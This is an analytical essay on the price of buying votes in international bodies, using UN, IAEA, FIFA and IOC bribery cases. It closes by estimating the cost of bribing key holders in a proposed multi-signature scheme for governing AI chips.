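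India's vote was not needed for either resolution to pass. The September resolution passed by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions, and would have passed without India even if every abstainer had voted no. The United States probably wanted India's support mainly because backing from a traditional leader of the non-aligned countries made it harder for Iran to portray the dispute as the West against everyone else.

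This also reduced what India needed in return for its vote. India could not save Iran by refusing, so it only had to weigh the nuclear agreement against blame at home and damage to its relations with Iran. In December 2006 the US Congress passed the law that the agreement required, and the agreement took effect in 2008. But the agreement as a whole is a poor measure of what India received for its vote, because the United States had offered it for other reasons too, including trade and India's growing power in Asia.

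### Later votes and the choice of a Director General

The Board has remained divided over Iran. In November 2024 it condemned Iran's lack of cooperation by 19 votes to 3, with 12 abstentions and one member not voting, Stars and Stripes reported. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. In June 2025 the Board formally found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions.

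With margins this large, the sponsors did not need to buy more votes. The November 2024 resolution received 19 votes, a majority of the whole Board, so it would have passed even if every other member had voted no. If the abstainers had still abstained, anyone buying votes for Iran would have had to get eight supporters to vote no to produce an 11 to 11 tie, which defeats a proposal.

The November count became public because diplomats anonymously described the closed-door vote to reporters. Private meetings with open voting suit a vote buyer because other members see each vote, while the seller's own public may have to rely on leaks. This lowers the seller's political risk at home. It protects sellers only to a limited extent in a prominent case such as Iran, because the results leak quickly and governments often explain their votes. It would protect them much more on a technical question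 that no reporter follows.

The secret ballot makes elections of the Director General, the Agency's head, harder to buy, but the required two-thirds majority can leave a very thin margin. In July 2009 Yukiya Amano of Japan won the final round with 23 votes. He would have needed 24 if all 35 Board members had voted for or against him, but one abstained, which lowered the requirement to 23. A buyer could have seen that a member had abstained but not which one. The count is not evidence that anyone asked a member to abstain.

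### How states bargain over seats

A state can also try to gain influence by getting onto the Board. The General Conference formally elects 22 governors, but in practice each regional group usually decides whose turn it is, as Mayhew explains. A state that wants an elected seat must therefore first join a regional group and win its support.

Davenport (2023), in *States Pass Resolution to Reform IAEA Board*, notes that some of the groups refuse new members to avoid more competition for their seats. She thinks Kazakhstan had trouble joining one because its uranium exports would have made it a strong candidate for a seat.

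Just before the 2025 General Conference, Kazakhstan announced that it would run for a Far East seat against the Philippines, whose turn it apparently was. Some governments feared that the dispute would disrupt the whole meeting. After negotiations on the conference floor, the Far East group agreed to admit Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan unless a member objected before the Board met in November. Kazakhstan has since joined the group, so it now has a way to obtain a seat.

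A bargain of this kind can be made without money. Kazakhstan had no seat to trade, but it could threaten a contested election, and the group could end the threat by admitting it. Mayhew describes exchanges of support, membership and procedural concessions, but no payments for seats.

Some of these bargains, like secret promises to pay for votes, have been hard to enforce. According to South Africa's delegation, the countries that negotiated the Agency's Statute in 1956 had an unwritten understanding that Africa and the Middle East would get one of three seats not reserved for any region. Morocco, the region's candidate for that seat, lost at the first election in 1957. Some governments did not accept that there had been an agreement, and African states had no way to enforce it. The region was not guaranteed three elected seats until an amendment to the Statute took effect in 1963.

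States have also considered how a change in the number of seats would affect their power to block decisions. In 1985 Spain proposed a Board of 44 members. Belgium argued that the plan could succeed because it preserved the "blocking third", enough votes to stop a decision that needs two-thirds, and that no expansion without this feature had any chance. The proposal failed, but Belgium's argument shows why a larger Board is not necessarily harder to control. If the new seats go to states that usually vote together, they may give an existing bloc the votes it lacks without anyone having to buy them individually.

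## Bribing the official instead of the state

A government casts its vote through a person, usually an ambassador, and bribing that person may cost far less than paying the government. A Security Council seat brings a country an average of $16 million a year in extra US aid. In the best-documented bribery case at the United Nations, a property developer got much of what he wanted by paying two ambassadors a total of well over $1 million in about five years.

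### Two kinds of purchase

A country bears the consequences of its vote whether its government or its ambassador sells it. Money paid to the government goes to the treasury or to public projects, but an ambassador who sells the vote keeps the money.

Bribing the official lowers the price because, in Dal Bó's terms, the decision loss (L) falls on the country. An ambassador who takes a bribe loses almost nothing when a bad proposal passes. Only the vote cost (c) remains, and for a corrupt official this is mainly the risk of dismissal or prison. If an ambassador sees a 5 percent chance of getting caught, and getting caught would cost $2 million in fines and lost income, c is $100,000. Nine votes in a committee of 15 then cost $900,000, even if the decision costs each country $1 billion. The buyer doesn't need pivotal bribes, because there is almost no L to compensate. A unanimity rule adds little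 protection, since bribing all 15 ambassadors costs $1.5 million, compared with $16.5 million for 15 governments in the earlier example.

But a bribed ambassador may not be able to deliver the vote. On important questions the capital sends instructions, and it can recall an ambassador who ignores them. If a bribe costs b and the ambassador can deliver with probability q, each delivered vote costs

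b / q.

If b is $1 million, this is less than $16 million when q is above one in 16. The value of q may be close to zero on a resolution about war and close to one on a technical question that nobody in the capital follows.

A government can overrule its ambassador only before the vote. In March 1980 the United States voted for Security Council Resolution 465, which condemned Israeli settlements. President Carter announced two days later that the vote had been a mistake caused by poor communication, but the resolution stood. No bribery was involved, but a government that discovers after a vote that its ambassador was bribed can't undo the vote either, because the treaty-law rule on corrupted representatives doesn't cover resolutions.

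### The president of the General Assembly

Ng Lap Seng, a developer from Macau, wanted the UN to make his planned convention centre the permanent site of an annual conference on cooperation among developing countries. Judge Reena Raggi detailed the prosecution's evidence in her 2019 ruling on his appeal.

In 2009 Ng made Francis Lorenzo, the Dominican Republic's deputy ambassador to the UN, president of a media company that Ng owned, and paid him $20,000 a month. Ng later added $30,000 a month through a company that Lorenzo's brother ran. These and other payments came to more than $1 million by 2015.

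At Lorenzo's suggestion, Ng also recruited John Ashe, the ambassador of Antigua and Barbuda, who became president of the General Assembly in 2013. Ng paid for a family holiday in New Orleans and then sent Ashe $2,500 to $6,000 a month, disguised as consulting fees for Ashe's wife. He also provided $20,000 for Ashe in November 2013 and $200,000 for a concert in 2014. If the monthly payments ran for about 45 months, Ashe's share was between $330,000 and $490,000, not counting the holiday or any money for his office.

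For this, the two ambassadors placed a letter in the Assembly's official record in 2012 that reported support for a centre. In 2013 they had it reissued "for technical reasons", with new paragraphs that named Ng's company. They then obtained a letter of support from the UN office that ran the conference, and in December 2014 that office signed an agreement with Ng.

The link between money and action is much clearer here than in the aid statistics. After a month without progress on the letter of support, Ng had a subordinate threaten to stop paying Lorenzo. The $20,000 for Ashe followed ten days later, and the letter came after more meetings.

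None of this involved a vote, because an accredited ambassador can put a document in the official record without asking the other members. Ng therefore needed only two people, while a resolution would have needed a majority of the Assembly. Lorenzo and Ashe started work on a resolution in 2015 but dropped the plan after Ng's arrest.

A jury convicted Ng in 2017. The judge sentenced him to four years in prison and a $1 million fine, and ordered him to forfeit $1.5 million and pay the UN about $303,000. Lorenzo pleaded guilty and testified against Ng. He avoided prison but had to forfeit $1 million, pay more than $200,000 in restitution and do 250 hours of community service, according to the law firm Willkie.

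In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former UN General Assembly President and Five Others Charged*, prosecutors put the total paid to Ashe at more than $1.3 million, including money from other business interests. He died in an accident in June 2016, before his trial, so no court ruled on his own guilt (JURIST, *Former UN General Assembly president dies while under corruption investigation*, 2016).

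### Gift boxes for a president

Patrick Ho ran a non-profit organization that was funded by the Chinese company CEFC China Energy and had consultative status at the UN. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Head of Organization Backed by Chinese Energy Conglomerate Sentenced* describes two schemes that both began when he came to New York for the General Assembly in 2014.

To win oil rights for CEFC, Ho's delegation gave President Idriss Déby of Chad gift boxes containing $2 million in cash. Déby refused the bribe but later agreed to take the money as a donation to the country, and Ho wrote a letter falsely claiming that he had meant it that way from the start. Whether the $2 million was a bribe or a gift to the state thus depended on who kept it. CEFC did not get the advantage it wanted.

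In Uganda, Ho cultivated Sam Kutesa, the foreign minister, during Kutesa's year as president of the General Assembly. In May 2016, well after that year had ended, Ho paid him $500,000, which went to an account in the name of a charitable foundation. Ho also arranged $500,000 in cash for President Yoweri Museveni. In return he wanted business for CEFC, and Kutesa steered an opportunity to buy a bank to the company.

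A jury convicted Ho in December 2018, and he received three years in prison and a $400,000 fine. The governments of Chad and Uganda denied that their leaders had taken bribes. Ho used the UN mainly to meet people, and the favors he tried to buy were in Chad and Uganda. No UN vote was involved, although the case is sometimes described as UN corruption.

### Votes for the World Cup and the Olympics

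FIFA, football's governing body, is made up of national football associations rather than states, and members of the International Olympic Committee (IOC) sit as individuals. Both are still useful comparisons, because their members sold votes and no government could formally instruct or recall them.

FIFA's 24-member executive committee used to choose the World Cup host by secret ballot. *United States of America against Charles Blazer*, the U.S. Department of Justice's charges against an American committee member who pleaded guilty, describes a trip to Morocco before the 1992 vote on the 1998 tournament. Morocco's bid committee offered a bribe to another football official, who accepted, and Blazer later telephoned to ask when the money would come. The Moroccans paid, but France won. Because the ballot was secret, the Moroccans couldn't check whether they had got the vote they paid for.

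A later indictment gives alleged prices for votes cast in 2010 on who would host the 2018 and 2022 World Cups. The Jakarta Post's *New bribe details on 2018, 2022 World Cup votes as execs charged* (2020) reports that prosecutors alleged Jack Warner of Trinidad received $5 million to vote for Russia, and Rafael Salguero of Guatemala was to get $1 million. Prosecutors also said that Ricardo Teixeira of Brazil and Nicolás Leoz of Paraguay took bribes to vote for Qatar. Warner has denied wrongdoing, and Russia and Qatar denied buying votes.

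Only 22 members voted in 2010, because FIFA had suspended two others. Russia won in the second round with 13 votes. If Warner and Salguero both voted for Russia but would have chosen another bidder without payment, then without their votes Russia would have had 11, one short of a majority, and the voting would have gone to a third round. Qatar won its final round 14 to 8, so losing two votes would not have changed the result. Warner's higher price may reflect more than his own vote, since he headed Salguero's regional confederation.

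Bribing IOC members seems to have cost much less. Salt Lake City won the 2002 Winter Games in 1995 with 54 of 89 votes. In 1998 a local television station revealed a letter about tuition payments for an IOC member's daughter. After inquiries, the IOC expelled six members and four more resigned. Prosecutors alleged that the city's bid leaders had spent about $1 million in cash, gifts and favours on more than a dozen members, an average of less than $85,000 each. A judge acquitted both bid leaders in 2003, so the IOC's expulsions are stronger evidence of misconduct than the criminal case.

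### The Seabed Authority election of 2024

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. In July 2024 its council proposed two candidates for secretary-general (International Seabed Authority, 2024). Brazil had nominated Leticia Carvalho, an ocean scientist, and Kiribati had nominated Michael Lodge, the incumbent. Kiribati was working with a mining company that hoped to apply for a licence.

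Carvalho said that Kiribati's ambassador, Teburoro Tito, had tried to bribe her to drop out. Woody's *The future of deep sea mining hinges on a contentious election* (2024) reports that Tito said he had only suggested she step aside, and that Lodge denied any involvement. The Star's *Nasty fight over seabed agency leadership* (2024), reprinted from the *New York Times*, describes the alleged inducement as a possible job offer. It also mentions allegations of payments to help secure votes and of misuse of the agency's funds.

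If somebody did offer Carvalho a job, the offer made economic sense. With only two candidates, one withdrawal would have settled the election. A post in the organization would also have cost the person offering it nothing, because the member states pay the salaries. But suggesting that a rival step aside is ordinary diplomacy, and no court has tested either account.

Carvalho beat Lodge by 79 votes to 34, according to ABC News' *International Seabed Authority elects new secretary general amid concerns over deep-sea mining*. Lodge would have needed 23 of her supporters to switch to him to win. The ballot was secret, and more than 30 states could not vote because they owed dues, according to Asia Pacific Report's *New head of UN deep-sea mining regulator vows to restore neutrality*. Paying those dues would have been another way to gain votes, but without any switches Lodge would have needed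 46 new ones. If anyone did pay for votes on his behalf, they bought far too few to change the result.

### What the known prices are worth

| Person | Sum | What the payer wanted | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Ashe | over $1.3 million from all payers (alleged) | UN documents and support for business projects | first arrests concerned $4.5 million in cash brought into the US |
| Francis Lorenzo | over $1 million | the same documents, and an agreement | the same arrests |
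| Idriss Déby | $2 million, which he refused as a bribe | oil rights | US investigation; a go-between testified |
| Sam Kutesa | $500,000 | business in Uganda | US investigation; the wire passed through New York |
| Jack Warner | $5 million (alleged) | a vote for Russia | US investigation of FIFA |
| Rafael Salguero | $1 million promised (alleged) | a vote for Russia | US investigation of FIFA |
| IOC members | under $85,000 each on average (alleged) | votes for Salt Lake City | a leaked letter |

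Such a table can include only detected bribes. Large payments are easier to find because they pass through banks, need false contracts and often leave tax unpaid. Suppose officials take 100 bribes of $50,000 and 20 bribes of $1 million, and investigators find 2 percent of the small ones and 20 percent of the large ones. The average bribe is about $208,000, but the average detected bribe is about $683,000.

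Other errors understate the price. Investigators may find only part of what a person received, and the most expensive bribes may be the best hidden, for example as a well-paid job after the official leaves office. Nearly all these cases are also American prosecutions, so money that never touched the United States is mostly missing. Still, the table probably overstates the price of bribing a typical official, especially because the UN payments bought years of help rather than a single act.

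The trials show that at least some officials with access to UN procedures will work for less than a tenth of what a Council seat brings a country in a year, but they don't establish the price of a Security Council vote. The officials from six countries whom the *Sunday Times* filmed in 2010 at least discussed selling whaling votes, but no court established a price.

### Criminal law

The UN Convention against Corruption, which almost every state has joined, requires each member to make it a crime to bribe its officials or for them to take bribes. An ambassador who sells a vote should therefore be liable at home. But the home government may not prosecute, either because a trial would embarrass it or because its leaders shared the money.

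The Convention is weaker on bribes to officials of other countries and of international organizations. Article 16 requires states to punish the payer only if the bribe was meant to win an advantage in international business. States need only consider punishing the official who accepts. A mining company that bought a vote on seabed rules would probably fall under Article 16, but a government agent who bought a vote on condemning a war might not.

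American law has similar limits. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act covers payments to foreign officials to win or keep business. Since 2023, a separate law has made it a crime for those officials to demand or accept such bribes. Another statute covers organizations that receive more than $10,000 a year in federal money, if the bribe concerns business worth at least $5,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*.

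Ng argued that the UN was not an "organization" under the federal-funds statute. He also argued that both laws required proof that he had bought a formal "official act", which excludes merely arranging a meeting or expressing support. The appeals court rejected both arguments. Its ruling makes it easier to prosecute someone who pays an ambassador to lobby colleagues before a vote. But the federal-funds law would stop protecting an organization if the United States withdrew all its funding.

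Diplomatic immunity can also hinder prosecution. Raymond (2015), in *Ex-U.N. diplomat in bribe case likely faces more charges*, reported that prosecutors did not charge Ashe with bribery at first, citing his possible immunity. They instead charged him with failing to declare the bribes as income, because they said immunity did not cover tax crimes. Lorenzo also claimed immunity, but a judge ruled that diplomats who are US citizens, as he was, have it only for official acts, according to Reuters' *Suspended U.N. diplomat lacks immunity from U.S. bribe case* (2016). The Dominican Republic had suspended him by then. Ng was a private businessman and had no immunity to claim.

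A foreign ambassador with full immunity would be harder to prosecute. The ambassador's government can waive the immunity. The 1946 convention on UN privileges requires it to do so if immunity would impede justice and a waiver would not harm the purpose of the immunity, but no court can force it to. For UN staff, the Secretary-General decides. In a statement quoted by Lee of Inner City Press, the UN said it had waived officials' immunity so they could testify in Ng's trial. If one diplomat bribes another, both may have immunity, and their governments would then decide whether anyone goes to court.

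Prosecution also depends on political priorities. More than 50 people and companies were charged in the American investigation of football, and more than 30 pleaded guilty. In May 2026 a judge dismissed the cases against two defendants whom a jury had convicted of bribery over broadcasting rights, because the Justice Department said the case no longer fitted its priorities. Bloomberg Government's *World Cup Bribery Convictions at Risk as US Wins Dismissals* (2026) reports that four others had asked for the same treatment. The dismissals did not rest on a finding that no bribes were paid. Buyers and sellers who expect prosecutors to lose interest have less to fear, which lowers c and therefore the price.

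### Aid that helps the leader

A donor can take a middle course between paying a state and paying a person by giving aid to the state and letting its leader decide where to spend it. A president who builds roads in a loyal region gains political support without taking any money, and a prosecutor would find it very hard to treat the road as a bribe.

Berlin, Desai and Olofsgård (2020), in *Trading Favors?*, examined where the World Bank placed its projects to see whether leaders get this freedom while their countries serve on the Security Council. The final data cover 2,043 regions in 134 countries from 1995 to 2014, and 55 of those countries served on the Council at least once, according to Misum's *Trading Favors?* (2022), a summary of the published study.

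The researchers identified two kinds of favoured region: the one where the leader was born, and those where the leader's ethnic group was dominant. Simplified, their model is

ln(expected projects) = a × (on the Council) + b × (favoured region) + d × (on the Council × favoured region) + region baseline + controls.

Here *a* is the increase every region gets during a Council term, and *d* is the additional increase for favoured regions. The region baseline works like the country baselines in the earlier studies, and accounts for a home region that attracts aid because it is always unusually poor.

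Regions in general received more projects while their country was on the Council. In the published study, regions of the leader's ethnic group got a further increase in projects and money, but leaders' birth regions did not. The pattern was stronger in countries that always voted with the United States. It came mainly from the World Bank's interest-bearing loans and was weaker in its grants and interest-free loans, which the Bank allocates more by fixed rules. One would expect this if powerful shareholders were granting favours where the rules left them room to do so.

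The finding is not very stable. The 2020 draft found no consistent extra increase for either kind of region, except possibly for ethnic regions outside Africa, where the increase only partly made up for the fewer projects those regions got in other years. DiLorenzo's *International Politics and the Subnational Allocation of World Bank Development Projects* (2023) also found little evidence that a Council seat affected favouritism within countries. It is also odd that ethnic regions benefited and birth regions did not, since a leader who wanted to reward supporters would presumably favour both. The World Bank's checks on projects may be better at detecting favouritism in a road to the president's home town than in a road to a wider ethnic area.

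## What it would cost to buy control of jointly held AI chip keys

A decision by the Security Council or the IAEA Board takes effect only if governments carry it out. A 2025 proposal for governing AI would remove that step. Several states would each hold a cryptographic key, and AI chips around the world would automatically apply any rule that enough of those states had signed. Anyone who bought enough signatures would therefore secure compliance with the rule as well as its approval.

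### A processor that enforces rules

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design called flexHEG. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which would have access to all the data and instructions going in and out. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, a sensor would trigger deletion of the secret keys inside. It could also blow tiny fuses that destroy the AI chip.

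In its simplest form, the guarantee processor would only verify claims, for example that a company trained a model with less than a stated amount of computing. It could also enforce rules, such as a ban on training very large models without certain safety features. The power to change the rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how a chip would check an update under a k-of-n rule. The processor computes a digital fingerprint of the new software and checks each signature against the fingerprint and a stored list of authorised signers. It skips unknown signers, counts each authorised signer once and accepts the update when the count reaches k.

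With 35 key holders and k set at 18, an update always needs 18 signatures, however many holders abstain. On the IAEA Board, by contrast, abstentions lower the number of votes needed. Paying key holders to stay away can therefore block an update but can't help to pass one.

Anyone with the public keys can also check who signed an update, so a buyer can pay only the holders that signed and can tell whether a signature was pivotal. Refusals are harder to confirm because, as Petrie and Aarne point out, proving that a holder did not sign something would probably take evidence from every device that contains its key. A buyer who paid for refusals would see that no new rule had appeared, but not which holders had kept their promise.

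### Two ways to share the keys

In an appendix to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) compare two arrangements. In their basic design, a small set of approvers, probably major states or blocs, must all sign a new rule, so each has a veto. This makes it hard for any group to abuse the system, but it also lets the approver least worried about a risk decide whether there will be a rule against it.

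The alternative is a k-of-n vote among more states. Some states could have more votes than others, and a large multinational company might be powerful enough to negotiate a vote for itself.

Aarne and Petrie worry about collusion under this second design. A controlling coalition could slow down a type of chip used mainly by one state, or force a leading AI state to share its technology. They expect major states to demand enough votes to block new rules on their own, which would in effect make them approvers. They also see a possible benefit, since a supermajority could restrain a state that was becoming too powerful.

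In their text, blocking takes n−k votes, which is one too few. If a rule needs ten of 15 votes to pass and five holders refuse, the other ten can still pass it. Blocking takes n−k+1 votes, or six in this example.

The corrected number limits how many states can have a veto. Two states with six votes each would hold 12 of the 15, leaving too few for a third veto. If k were 11, five votes would be enough to block, so three states could each have a veto, but they would hold all 15 votes. A 15-vote system with three rival powers that each insist on a veto therefore becomes the first design.

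Aarne and Petrie suggest that, under the first design, smaller states could share a key and act as one approver. This would give them a say, but could also make them a cheap target for vote-buying. Suppose 15 small states share a key and use it only if a majority of them agree. Eight of them could then block any new rule by withholding the key's signature, even if all the major powers want the rule.

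### Expiring updates

Each update would expire after a set period, for example three months, and a chip would lock if its owner had not installed a newer one by then. This would prevent owners from avoiding new rules by keeping old software, but a failed negotiation could shut down the world's AI chips.

Aarne and Petrie therefore let some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the lifetime of the current software. Under their basic design, one approver could block a new rule, but the others could keep the chips running under the old one.

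If an extension needs signatures from e of the n holders, preventing it takes n−e+1 refusals. A low e therefore protects against a lockdown, but it also makes it easier to extend old rules in secret. All the holders might sign a stricter update while a few of them secretly sign an extension of the old rules for use in their own data centres, where the chips would have no record of the newer update. If e were 1, a buyer would need only one holder's signature to do this.

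If extensions need a majority of three approvers, any two can force a lockdown by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie note that the two could use this power to make demands of the third. They add that some people might welcome this if a group demanded more safety or a fairer distribution of AI's benefits. A group that demands either in return for its signature is asking for a side payment, even if its cause is good.

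The design could also include a baseline ruleset for chips to fall back on instead of locking. It might allow any computation on a small enough group of chips, along with work the approvers had already permitted. A lockdown would then do much less harm to ordinary users but would still stop large-scale AI research. Aarne and Petrie expect the baseline to be too difficult for early versions.

### What exists in December 2026

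Today's chips already use signatures to decide whether to accept software, but usually only one party signs. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, checks that its firmware has a valid signature before running it. The manufacturer normally holds the signing key, so in voting terms this is a 1-of-1 rule.

Shared control is much less advanced. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". FlexHEG was on the third step, for mechanisms that still require research and development. A related idea, requiring several parties to sign before a large training run can start, was rated speculative. Ansari found no prototype of it and no settled answer to how states would manage the keys, who would choose the signers, or what would happen if a signer did not respond.

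More recent measures concern where chips are rather than who sets their rules. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require a way to track the location of advanced AI chips. In November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills that senators might add to the annual defence act, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). An industry group called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible", but a sponsor said Nvidia had privately told him it could meet them.

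*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes one such check, which estimates a chip's location from how quickly it responds to trusted servers. Governments do not yet use this check to enforce export controls. The paper stresses that these methods detect violations but do not enforce rules by themselves.

Nvidia has its own monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, which gives no group of states a vote. Nvidia says the tool runs on more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to AiSeek's *NVIDIA Expands National Security and Export Control Compliance Plan* (2026). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so the tool covers about 0.5 percent of them at most.

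Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027. They estimated that chips with built-in guarantee processors would displace other chips in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. If a manufacturer started in December 2026, that would happen between 2030 and 2034. Adding the processors to existing chips would be faster but less secure.

Nobody can buy a flexHEG signature yet, so any price for one is an estimate by analogy.

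### What a buyer could want

A buyer might want one of four things:

- A new rule, for example a higher limit on training or a restriction on chips that a rival uses.
- A blocked rule. A company about to train a very large model might pay to prevent a new limit.
- An extension of the old rules, either openly or for use in a few data centres after everyone else has updated.
- A lockdown. This would suit a state that had found a way to disable the guarantee processors on its own chips, because everyone else's would stop working. The threat alone could win concessions.

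The number of holders a buyer needs depends on the act and the body. The table covers three possible bodies, on the assumption that a simple majority can extend the old rules.

| What the buyer wants | Three powers that must all sign | 10 of 15 holders | 18 of 35 holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| a new rule | 3 | 10 | 18 |
| a blocked rule | 1 | 6 | 18 |
| an extension of the old rules | 2 | 8 | 18 |
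| a lockdown | 2 | 8 | 18 |

A buyer that already holds a key needs to pay one fewer holder. If the buyer is one of the three powers, it can block a rule without paying anyone and needs only one partner to lock down the chips.

A buyer who pays six of the 15 holders to block a new rule does not usually need to pay the others to extend the old one. Those nine have to choose between extending it and letting their own chips lock, so they will probably extend it without payment.

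The price of a new rule may also depend on how the buyer presents it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that changing a number within a set range, such as a computing limit, could require fewer signatures than changing the whole system. If eight of the 15 holders could raise the limit, a buyer who wanted only that would need to pay two fewer holders than one who wanted to change the whole system.

### Applying the observed prices

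The highest estimate is that a Security Council member receives an extra $45 million in US aid (in 1996 dollars) in a year when the Council's work is important. At that price, ten of 15 key holders would cost $450 million a year and six would cost $270 million. US consumer prices have risen about 2.1-fold since 1996, so these sums are about $950 million and $570 million in 2026 dollars.

The median IAEA technical-cooperation grant was $346,741 a year in 2009 dollars. Paying eighteen governors that much would cost $6.2 million a year, or about $10 million in today's dollars.

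John Ashe, a former president of the UN General Assembly, allegedly took a total of $1.3 million in bribes, or about $1.8 million in today's money. This would be the price of buying an official rather than a state.

| Price per holder, in 2026 dollars | 6 holders | 10 holders | 18 holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council seat in an important year: $95 million | $570 million | $950 million | $1.7 billion |
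| Council seat in an average year: $34 million | $200 million | $340 million | $600 million |
| Council seat in an important year, leaving out years without US aid: $27 million | $160 million | $270 million | $490 million |
| one UN ambassador (alleged): $1.8 million | $11 million | $18 million | $33 million |
| median IAEA grant: $0.54 million | $3.2 million | $5.4 million | $10 million |

The estimated cost depends far more on which price is used than on the number of key holders. Going from ten holders to 18 raises the cost by 80 percent, while going from the IAEA price to the highest Council price multiplies it by about 175.

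The IAEA figure is the weakest because no study has shown that a grant bought a vote on the Board. The figure only shows how little a vote might cost if governments valued it no more than an ordinary development project. The Council figures rest on better evidence, but they measure what members received, which may be more or less than what their votes would have cost.

None of these prices applies to the three powers that must all sign. The Council figures leave out the permanent members, and nobody has measured what it would take to buy a permanent member's vote. The nearest case, India's nuclear agreement with the United States, is a poor guide to the price of a vote.

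The Council and IAEA prices are also annual. A buyer has to keep paying to keep blocking rules but needs the signatures only once to get a new one.

### Small sums for the AI industry

The biggest American technology companies together spend more than $400 billion a year on data centres and equipment, or about $1.1 billion a day. Buying ten key holders at the highest Council price would cost less than these companies spend in a day.

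Petrie and Aarne outline a research programme to produce a working flexHEG at the much smaller cost of $10 million to $100 million. At the IAEA price, buying a majority of 35 key holders would cost about as much as the cheapest version of that programme.

A buyer cares how much the rule is worth. If the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips cost $25,000 each, a rough assumption, they are worth about $500 billion. A rule change that raised their value by 1 percent would be worth about $5 billion to the owners. Paying ten holders $95 million each would cost the owners less than a fifth of that.

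But the owners would have to share the bill, and each would prefer to let the others pay. A state seeking a military advantage would not have to split the cost, and it might value control at far more than $5 billion.

### How much a key holder has to lose

Council prices may not apply to key holders, who could have more to lose. An elected Council member often votes on a conflict far away, while a key holder would be voting on rules for chips that its own companies, hospitals and armed forces might use.

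In theory, the price depends on each holder's decision loss (L) and vote cost (c). To get a new rule passed in the 10-of-15 body, a buyer using simple bribes pays 10 holders L + c each, while a buyer using pivotal bribes pays 11 holders only c each.

| Decision loss (L) | Vote cost (c) | Simple bribes | Pivotal bribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $5 million | $550 million | $55 million |
| $50 million | $50 million | $1 billion | $550 million |
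| $1 billion | $5 million | $10 billion | $55 million |
| $1 billion | $50 million | $10.5 billion | $550 million |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $20 billion | $11 billion |
| $100 billion | $50 million | $1,000 billion | $550 million |

In the second row, simple bribes cost $100 million per holder, which is close to the highest Council price. If key holders would sell for about that much, a buyer who values a rule at $5 billion can easily afford to buy control.

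With simple bribes, buying control stops being worthwhile when L + c passes $500 million, because ten holders then cost more than the rule is worth. That is 1 percent of a year's output for a country with a $50 billion economy. Many countries could lose that much from a bad rule on AI chips, so a small state that depends heavily on AI might be too expensive to bribe, while one that hardly uses it would still be cheap.

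With pivotal bribes, the answer changes only when the vote cost, c, passes about $455 million. A government might face a cost that high if its voters were sure to remove it for signing or its allies would punish it. On a technical update that few people understand, c could be close to zero.

The last row of the table is misleading, though, because the buyer would owe $1,000 billion if one holder backed out, and nobody would believe that it could pay. A buyer with $50 billion can credibly promise full compensation only when L + c is at most $5 billion per holder. A very high decision loss therefore protects the keys, because holders would not believe the promise that the cheap method depends on.

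A buyer can also save money without promising anything about pivotal votes, by exploiting the holders' uncertainty about one another. Suppose their losses range evenly from zero to $2 billion, with an average of $1 billion, and each holder knows only its own. By Louis-Sidois and Musolff's formula, bribing all 15 would cost about

$2 billion × 10 × 0.214 = $4.3 billion,

leaving vote costs aside. Bribing only ten would cost $20 billion. The holders' average loss is well above the $500 million limit, but the purchase would still be worth making for a buyer who valued the rule at $5 billion.

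### Holders that will not sell

Some states may refuse any offer. Aarne and Petrie's model of a race between two powers shows why a major power might. In the model, a stable agreement is worth 1 to each power, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. In their example, winning is worth 1.5 and an uncontrolled race carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe.

Suppose that one power sells a signature that gives its rival a 90 percent chance of winning. The seller's expected value drops from 1 to

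1.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.135.

It has lost about 87 percent of its position's value. For a country with an economy of $20 trillion, even 1 percent of a year's output is $200 billion, more than twice what ten Council members would receive in 90 years at the highest price. Aarne and Petrie admit that the model exaggerates the loss by treating defeat as no better than catastrophe, but the exaggeration would have to be enormous for an ordinary aid payment to be enough.

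Most updates would not decide a race, however. A great power that would never sell control of the chips might still trade its signature on a minor limit for a tariff cut. A buyer who wants to block a rule needs only one of the three powers to withhold its signature, and that power may already dislike the rule.

In the 10-of-15 body, a few holders that refuse all offers make a large difference:

| Holders that refuse any offer | What a new rule costs |
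|---|---|
| up to four | 11 × c with pivotal bribes |
| five | 10 × (L + c), because every remaining holder is pivotal |
| six or more | no sum is enough |

With L at $1 billion and c at $50 million, the price of control rises from $550 million to $10.5 billion when a fifth holder refuses to sell, and a sixth refusal makes the purchase impossible. Blocking the body is much easier, because a buyer needs only six holders to withhold their keys. Ten holders would have to refuse all offers to make that impossible.

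This makes the choice of key holders at least as important as the choice of k. Six reliable states can block a bad rule under the 10-of-15 design, but blocking one in the 35-seat body takes 18. Reliability also has to mean more than refusing money, because coercion, capture by chipmakers or shared loyalties among the holders could give someone control without any payment.

### A rival buyer

AI rules affect several powerful states and companies, so a buyer may face competition. In Groseclose and Snyder's model, a rival with the last word forces the first buyer to pay for a larger coalition. If the rival would spend $5 billion to stop the rule, and c is $50 million, the first buyer's cheapest choice in the 10-of-15 body is to bribe all 15 holders, at a total cost of

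15 × ($5 billion / 6 + $50 million) = $13.25 billion.

A lone buyer using pivotal bribes would pay $550 million. Competition from a rival buyer therefore protects the keys better than almost any realistic vote cost, provided that the rival has a chance to bid.

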